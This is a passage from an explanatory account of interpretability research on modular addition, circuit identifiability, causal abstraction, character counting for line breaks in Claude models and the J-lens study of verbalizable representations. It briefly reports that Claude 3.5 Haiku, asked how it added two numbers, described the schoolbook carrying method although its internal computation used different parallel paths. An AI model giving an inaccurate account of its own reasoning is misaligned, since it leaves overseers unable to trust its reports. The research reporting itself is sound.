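For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. From then until about pass 9,400, the network was building the rotation circuit. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only after that, as the network lost what it had memorised.

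Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, probably causes grokking. The rotation method works with smaller weights than memorising does. These networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar.

Computing either measure requires knowing the five frequencies, which came from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures this way and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures explain this jump well in hindsight, but Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a jump would come.

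### Clocks and pizzas

Another network can place its numbers on circles and add perfectly without using this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. The standard kind used the method above, which they call the clock. The other kind, whose attention weights were fixed regardless of the input, used a method they call the pizza.

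The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint between 12 and 4, which also add up to 4 modulo 12, lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. The midpoint between 10 and 6, which have the same sum, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All these midpoints are on one line through the centre, and every sum has its own line. The network works out which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

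To treat the two ends of a line alike, the network needs an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily supply. The clock needs to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention makes that possible, because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. The two methods give slightly different scores:

$$\text{clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

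Because of the extra factor, a pizza network should be less confident about pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, and the factor is zero. The fixed-attention network's logits depended on the difference between the two numbers in this way, but the standard network's did not. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle but 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

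Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with partly fixed attention, and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock as they let more of the attention vary. Many networks used neither method. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% had clearly circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these unexplained. So a circle in the embeddings is weak evidence that a network uses the clock, and networks often learn the task without it.

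The two methods may still be the same at a more abstract level. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that describes all the known addition algorithms as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

### Many explanations for one network

The clock and pizza algorithms occur in different networks, and a good enough experiment can tell them apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network doing a single task has only one valid explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation also passes the usual tests.

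Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It is small enough to search exhaustively, and they did so in two ways. Starting from the network, they deleted every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could stand for.

A neuron can often be read as computing more than one logical function. Suppose it outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if outputs above 0.3 count as true, and AND if the cut-off is 0.7. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

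Méloux and colleagues also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A group counted as a match only if changing its neurons had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

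XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise added in training), so many explanations can fit it. Far fewer formulas can fit 12,769 sums. The first search also judged circuits mainly by their outputs, which is a weak test. But the 159 matches had passed an intervention test, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not always need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who wants only to predict or control a network could use whichever explanation works. Uniqueness does matter when someone claims that a network uses one method rather than another, and for such claims they suggest stricter causal criteria and several independent kinds of test.

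### When does an algorithm explain a network?

The intervention test comes from a theory called causal abstraction, which holds that an algorithm explains a network if swapping one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as swapping the matching activations in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for the whole field and uses it to describe activation patching, path patching and sparse autoencoders.

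Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 7, and the proposed algorithm first computes $S=a+b$ and then adds $c$. For 5 + 4 + 1, $S$ is 2 and the answer is 3. For 1 + 3 + 6, $S$ is 4. If we replace $S$ in the first sum with 4, the algorithm gives 4 + 1 = 5. The experimenter copies the activations that supposedly hold $S$ from the second run into the first. If the network also outputs 5, it passes the trial. The share of trials it passes is its interchange intervention accuracy.

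This is activation patching with an exact prediction. Finding the activations that hold $S$ is difficult because $S$ may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites the activations $h$ in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to recover ordinary activations. The map $\phi$ is usually linear, roughly a rotation of the space, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

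Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task explains every network that solves it. The key assumptions are that the activations in each layer still determine the input, and that each layer can lead to any output. A sufficiently flexible $\phi$ can then recognise the input, compute the algorithm's variables and, after a swap, pick activations that produce the required answer, so the experimenter credits the network with computation that $\phi$ performs.

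They showed that this can happen in practice with the task of picking the right name (as in "John gave a drink to"). Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, it reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. It also fitted small trained models that cannot do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In a model of 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. The most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model itself, so they may have learned some of the task too. (A linear map can at least handle the circles in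 Nanda and colleagues' network. The angle is not a linear function of the activations, but its cosine and sine are.)

Testing on new inputs looks more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that one learned from limited data will work on new cases. This resembles the old problem with probes, where a flexible classifier could memorise random labels. A map that works on names absent from its training data is much better evidence about the network, although testing on new examples with familiar names was not enough to expose the bad maps.

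### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add as one small part of learning to predict text. In the attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths. In the path for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum by combining a number in the 30s with one near 59 to get a sum near 92. Together, the two paths pick out 95.

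The features for particular pairs are there for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, the input to a feature is a sum of one contribution from each number, $f(x)+g(y)$. Suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5, so that it is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Since

$$[f(1)+g(4)]+[f(2)+g(3)]=[f(1)+g(3)]+[f(2)+g(4)],$$

and both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and recognising pairs such as "6 and 9" provides one.

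Interventions supported the idea that there are two paths. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92, so the first result may fit the explanation partly by luck.

Anthropic also asked the model how it had worked out the sum. Its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method correctly gives 95, but the graph shows a different one. The model may have learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do it by being trained to predict the right number.

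The last-digit path resembles a circle with ten positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such circles in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the state at a number $a$ as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\dots\big],\qquad T=2,5,10,100,$$

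where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. They add up to 540, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, they are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees and add up to 342, the position of 95. The first circle is precise about the last digit, and the second gives the approximate size even if it is a little noisy. Haiku's two paths could be doing much the same thing, although nobody has shown this by fitting a helix to Haiku.

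To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the state for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. Patching in the fitted nine-component helix instead raised it by 7.21. Nine components chosen by a standard statistical method, without any theory about numbers, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as integer division and multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

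In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. When all but about 1% of the neurons were set to their average activations, the model still got 80% of the test sums right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the MLP layers combine two helices into one, and they say that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated that step even in their small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the model uses the trigonometric identities, a method they call the clock. But the pizza method also turns two circles into a circle for the sum, so a helix for $a+b$ does not show which method the model uses. Nikankin and colleagues describe addition in language models as a collection of rules of thumb held in separate neurons, and Ameisen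 and colleagues regard their own results as broadly consistent with that. This description may overlap with the one based on rotations, since a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is both a rule of thumb and a reading from the circle of period 10.

The mechanism seems to work for more than digits. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism to answer "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. A separate circle for each would have seemed the obvious solution, since months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7.

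## Counting characters to decide where a line breaks

Language models also compute with numbers that, unlike those in "36+59", appear nowhere in the prompt. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model continuing such a text has to start a new line before a word would exceed that width, but it receives only tokens, without their character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out most of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

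The researchers' main example is a text wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 with its space, so Haiku should break the line first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to only 46. Haiku therefore needs the current count, the line width, the space left and the length of a word it has not yet written. The researchers also rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

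### Building the count

Haiku's embedding of a token includes the token's length, and five attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a rough count of the characters in the line. Each head uses the last newline token as an attention sink. One of them attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends only to the newline, its output points towards counts of 5 to 20, because the line must be short. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must be about eight tokens long. Tokens average roughly five characters, including spaces, so the head's output points towards a count of 40. The head then adjusts this estimate down if the tokens are short and up if they are long.

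The word "called" is roughly eight tokens into its line, so this head alone would give about 40 when the true count is 42. The other heads switch away from the newline at different distances. Together, the five heads explain 93% of the variance in the true count, and adding six heads from the second layer raises this to 97%. The MLP layers contributed about a quarter as much to the count as the heads, so Gurnee and colleagues left them out of this part of the analysis.

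### Why the count lies on a curve

To see how Haiku stores the count, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, from 1 to 150. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages lie along a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single number, the count, gives the position on it.

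A linear probe could also predict the count very accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This does not show that Haiku stores the count along one direction, because a linear probe would do equally well if the count followed a curve that rose steadily in one direction, like a spiral staircase.

A small example shows the problem with representing the count along one direction. Attention heads compare vectors by their dot products, so suppose a head has to match a count of 42 and the candidates are 41, 42 and 80.

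| How the count is stored | Match with 41 | Match with 42 | Match with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, with length equal to the count | 1,722 | 1,764 | 3,360 |
| One dimension per number | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A curve in six dimensions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

If the count is stored as length along one direction, 80 matches 42 almost twice as well as 42 matches itself. The vector for 150 would also be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and transformers rescale their vectors before each layer, which removes much of the difference. With one dimension per number, the head finds 42, but this takes 150 dimensions, and 41 would not match 42 at all, just as 80 would not. Haiku's count is imprecise (probes for it had a typical error of five characters), so the matching needs some tolerance.

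The curve in the last row combines three circles. As the count rises from 1 to 150, it goes around the first circle once, the second three times and the third seven times. The match is the average of the three cosines. With the first circle alone, 41 would have a match of 0.999, which is hard to tell from 1. Adding the two faster circles makes the gap below 1 about 20 times as large.

They also have the side effect that 85, at 0.47, matches 42 better than 80 does. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound in Haiku and call it ringing. It arises when a model squeezes many points into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours similar. The softmax mostly suppresses these weaker matches. Haiku's curve is only approximately made of circles, but they explain at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible directions do.

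Two experiments showed that Haiku uses the curve. In the first, removing the curve's main directions from an early layer seriously damaged Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the second, the researchers changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average vector for another count. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

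### Sensing the edge of the line

Each newline token carries a count of its own, the width of the line that has just ended, and these widths form a second curve. What Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two. Let $c_i$ be the direction for a count of $i$ and $w_k$ the direction for a width of $k$. The relevant part of the attention score is

$$s(i,k)=c_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,w_k ,$$

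and for a boundary head it is largest when $k$ is slightly greater than $i$. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is almost full.

In the residual stream, the two sets of directions have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices act on them, the best-matched pairs reach almost 1. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

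The matrices in effect rotate one curve along the other, much as adding a number rotates a point in modular addition. On the slowest circle in the example above, each character takes up 2.4 degrees, so rotating by 12 degrees moves every count forward by five. A count of 42 then lines up with a width of 47, and 95 with a width of 100, so the same rotation works for lines of any width.

A single boundary head cannot measure how many characters are left on the line, because its output is similar for 5 and for 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset, and their summed output gives an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. After finding one boundary head, the researchers predicted that there would have to be others, which is better evidence than a good fit to heads they had already seen. Again, removing the two-dimensional space mainly hurt newline predictions, and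 replacing the estimate of the characters left changed whether Haiku wrote "aluminum".

### Does the next word fit?

The last step takes account of the word Haiku is about to write. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching edge both activate a "break predictor", which raises the logit of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the reverse when the word just fits.

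Late in the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions. If the space left is plotted horizontally and the word's length vertically, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" at (8, 4), counting the space before each word. A diagonal line separates words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested a boundary of this kind on real text. Given one position that needed a newline and one that didn't, it scored the first higher 91% of the time. Some errors came from the simple three-dimensional classifier, and others from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word.

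This explains the decision when one next word is much more likely than the others. It is less clear how Haiku decides when several words of different lengths are plausible, or when the next word consists of several tokens. Haiku does not seem to give the newline the combined probability of all the words that are too long to fit.

### Inputs that throw the count off

Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In git diffs, which list changes to code, these heads attend instead to "@@", which marks a place where the count may need to restart.

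Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew some of these heads' attention away from the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the break correctly. The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a newline from its original 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of these were associated with code or used as separators, such as ">>" and "}}". The drop in probability correlated with how much each pair diverted the heads' attention.

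Unlike the repeated name that misled GPT-2, "@@" is something nobody would be likely to try without having looked at these heads. The comparison of 180 pairs used only one prompt, but "@@" also misled Haiku when it was asked directly which of two texts was shorter.

### The same curves in other models

Open models show similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families on text wrapped at 150 characters. The four GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks. Pythia-410m, though much smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64%, so the training text probably matters more than size. In the models that did well, three directions usually captured over 90% of the variance in the average vectors. The layer where the count was easiest to read came somewhat later than in Haiku and was never one of the first two.

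These results are correlational, and the analysis may exaggerate the resemblance. Principal component analysis tends to turn any smoothly changing quantity into waves that fit the range examined, and in the stronger models the helix made about one turn over the 150 characters tested.

Interventions give better evidence. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They began with prompts that asked for, say, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope", and found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the target length approaches. The model also uses these heads when it has to infer the length. After two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will match, and it stores the length at the mark that closes each string. The researchers took prompts with strings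 of 30, 40 or 50 characters and patched in the model's representations of the closing marks from prompts with strings of 10 to 24. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. As in Haiku, the heads compare two aligned curves, one for the target and one for the current position. The researchers also searched ordinary text and chats, and found signs that the model uses the same heads in DNA sequences, tables and tweets quoted in news articles.

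Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether a cleaner curve would make a model better at breaking lines. Llama-3.1-8B's line breaks initially missed the target by 13.5 characters on average. Training the model to move its count vectors closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks, reduced the error to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

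But copying the improved helix alone back into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9. Training must therefore have changed something else that matters, and copying other directions or later layers did recover much of the improvement. The helix is part of the mechanism, because removing it makes the error much worse, but noise in it doesn't explain most of the original model's mistakes.

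### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues started with the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, in which two character-count features were active on "called". One responds to counts from about 35 to 55 and the other to counts from about 45 to 65. The researchers then averaged every feature's activation at each count and found ten such features, with wider ranges at higher counts. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The curve reconstructed from the ten features closely follows the 150 average vectors, with slight kinks. Feature dictionaries of different sizes produced much the same ranges, so these features are probably not an accident of one training run.

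*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways features can capture a curve. A small group of features can span the whole space that contains the curve, or each feature can cover one stretch of it. Haiku's character-count features look like the second kind.

Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, with different drawbacks. Software can find features without being told what to look for, but it produces a large number of pieces and connections, which they call a complexity tax. If ten count features interact with ten width features, describing a boundary head takes a table of 100 numbers. The geometric description replaces the table with one rotation and explains why the head works at every width. But it takes researchers time to find, and they must already be able to identify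 and measure the quantity involved. That is easy for a count but much harder for something like the tone of an argument.

### Knowing what to measure

No everyday word means "characters since the last line break", but a short program can calculate that number exactly for any text. The researchers could therefore label as many tokens as they liked, average the vectors for each count and find the curve without translating any vector into a word. They could also replace the vector for 42 with the vector for another count and check the result against simple arithmetic. The words a model is ready to say would have been a poor guide here. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping the number words in a model's internal state changed the count it gave when asked but not where it broke the line.

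Researchers have to think of the right quantity before they can usefully calculate it. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without features, and made almost no progress. They had not separated the current count from the line width, and did not expect the width to be stored only at newlines. The features helped them find the right quantities, but not immediately, because dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on text with known widths. T-Tech likewise found that automatic labels for such features often sounded plausible but missed the counting.

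Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how Haiku combines the slightly different lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. It might take the longest line or give more weight to recent ones.

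## Which internal states a model can put into words

A Claude model that breaks lines at the right width can also state how long a line is, if someone asks. Both tasks need a character count, but a line break only needs a position on a curve, while the answer has to be a word such as "forty-six". In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to find the internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argues that a model uses these states for flexible reasoning and does much of its routine work without them. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, and while the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable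 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, see both close parallels with the brain and key differences.)

### From an activation to a list of words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the token next or later in the text.

To build the lens for layer $\ell$, start with the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$. A small change to this vector alters the final layer's vectors at the same position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for the effect of each number at layer $\ell$ on each number at the end. The researchers averaged the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, which gave them one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they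 multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own output step:

$$J_\ell=\underset{\text{texts},\;s\ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},\qquad p=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $z_s$ is the final layer's vector at position $s$. The result, $p$, gives every token a score, and sorting the scores produces a ranked list of tokens. The rows of $W_UJ_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token.

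Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose a small step in one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three contexts. The average is 2, so this direction represents "spider" in a form the model can say. If a step in another direction changes the logit by 6, −3 and −3, the average is zero, even though this step had the larger effect in the first context.

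The logit lens is the same calculation as the J-lens, with $J_\ell$ replaced by the identity matrix. On a prompt where the model had to work out that a planet was Mars and then give its colour, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58 (the paper numbers layers by percentage of the model's depth). The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. It is trained to match the final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

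Much of the J-lens's advantage comes from including later tokens. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model already looks up "basketball" at "Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there, but the model may well use it a few words later.

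The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could be combined to build any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. For example, suppose a plane has three J-lens vectors 120 degrees apart, and only one can be used at a time. The J-space is then three rays from the origin, and most of the plane lies outside it. If one ray points along the first axis, the activation (1, 0.2) splits into a J-space part, (1, 0), and a remainder, (0, 0.2).

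In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. Readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they just gave the next token, so most of the experiments concern the layers in between, roughly 38 to 92.

### Changing what a model reports

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. They then exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations, and the model answered "Rugby". If the matrix $V$ has the two J-lens vectors as its columns, the swap is

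$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ (the pseudoinverse) reads off how much of each vector $h$ contains and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" ends up with 0.5 and 3, and nothing else in it changes.

This result follows partly from the method, because the J-lens picks directions by their effect on what the model says. It would be more surprising if other representations of the same concept had no such effect. To check, the researchers recorded Sonnet's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting concept vector into a J-space part, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

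The researchers then repeated the swaps with one part at a time, rescaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for pure J-lens vectors. Swapping the remaining parts put it there in 5% of trials, which fell to zero when they also held the relevant J-space amounts fixed.

The rescaling slightly favors the J-space part, since the rest of a concept vector is normally almost four times as long. But in another experiment, the researchers injected a concept and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The rest of the vector produced few correct reports even at several times the strength, so length doesn't explain the difference.

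### Reasoning steps that stay out of the text

To answer that "the animal that spins webs" has 8 legs, a model has to identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in Sonnet's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6.

They ran the same kind of test on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the unspoken middle step with another item of the same type. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

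Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, "8". If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda considers a related possibility, that a model gets "Paris" by adding "capital city" to a general Frenchness, without France as a middle step. Nanda thinks the results at different depths make this unlikely for Claude, but in a replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

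The researchers also built a probe for each middle step, such as China, without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the step through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the middle steps. The J-space part of the probe typically held 10–15% of its variance. Across 90 questions, swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the rest worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the J-space part was held fixed. Most of the 28% therefore probably came from later layers reading the concept in the rest of the activation and writing it back into the J-space.

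While Opus 4.5 worked out "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at increasing depths, and activation patching showed that each number mattered at the same depths where it appeared. In a rhyming couplet, Sonnet planned to end on "the coming fight". Swapping the planned "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

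An intermediate step is more useful if many parts of the model can read it. The researchers made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and Sonnet answered for China each time. They also tested months, animals and number words, for 192 swaps in all. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words never worked at normal strength.

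The model's weights may explain how so many of its parts can read one vector. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. In these layers, 1% of the attention heads were especially good at copying J-lens vectors between positions without scrambling them. Removing those heads cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

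### Writing Spanish and naming Spanish

The J-space seems to matter for some uses of a fact and not for others. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in a language the text never named, such as Spanish, with four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. In each case they swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

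| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of task on nearly every trial and had almost no effect on the other two. The model therefore seems to have at least two ways of using the passage's language, only one of which depends on the word "Spanish".

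The word appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four kinds of task, and only the swap showed whether the model was using it. Like a probe, the J-lens can find a fact that the model isn't using for its current task.

The experiment doesn't show what keeps the continuation in Spanish. The swap left the passage unchanged, so attention heads could still read Spanish words from it directly. Such a route could work automatically, but finding it would take a circuit analysis like the one Wang and colleagues did for names in GPT-2.

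### Breaking a line and stating its length

For the character count, the researchers used eleven wrapped passages, each with three tasks. The first was to continue the text, which requires breaking lines at the right width. The second was to state how many characters a line had, and the third was to give the first letter of that number when written as a word. The swap replaced each number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties.

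When Sonnet continued one of these passages, it broke the line in about the right place, and no number appeared in the J-lens anywhere in the prompt. The swap did not move the break. When asked for the length of a line, Sonnet answered 46. Numbers appeared in the J-lens at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer to 65, where an exact swap would have given 66. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and after the swap it answered "S". The other passages followed the same pattern. Numbers appeared most often in the first-letter task, where the model had to use a number in another step but did not have to write it.

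The swap's failure to move the line break is weaker evidence than its failure to change the Spanish continuation. A swap exchanges the amounts of two words, so it changes almost nothing if neither is present. In the Spanish passages, the word was present, and the swap replaced it without affecting the continuation. For line breaks, it is more informative that Sonnet placed them correctly with no number in the J-lens. Sonnet may have used a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this experiment did not test for one.

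Asking for a property can therefore bring its name into the J-space. The researchers also saw this with grammar. Before a passage that called for an adjective, they asked the model either to predict the next word or to name its part of speech. The model got both right, but "adjective" appeared in the J-lens only when they asked for the part of speech.

The name can also appear when the property is absent. When Sonnet was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" appeared much higher in its readouts. The researchers also used a probe that distinguished the two languages, with the probe's J-space part removed. Its output hardly changed with the instruction, although it responded strongly to real Python. The model had apparently added a label without changing how it represented the code. The researchers haven't found the mechanism that moves a property into the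 J-space.

### Suppressing the J-space

The swaps test one concept at a time. To see what the J-space does in general, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid blocking the answer itself. They ran this ablation on fourteen tasks, using bands of three different widths.

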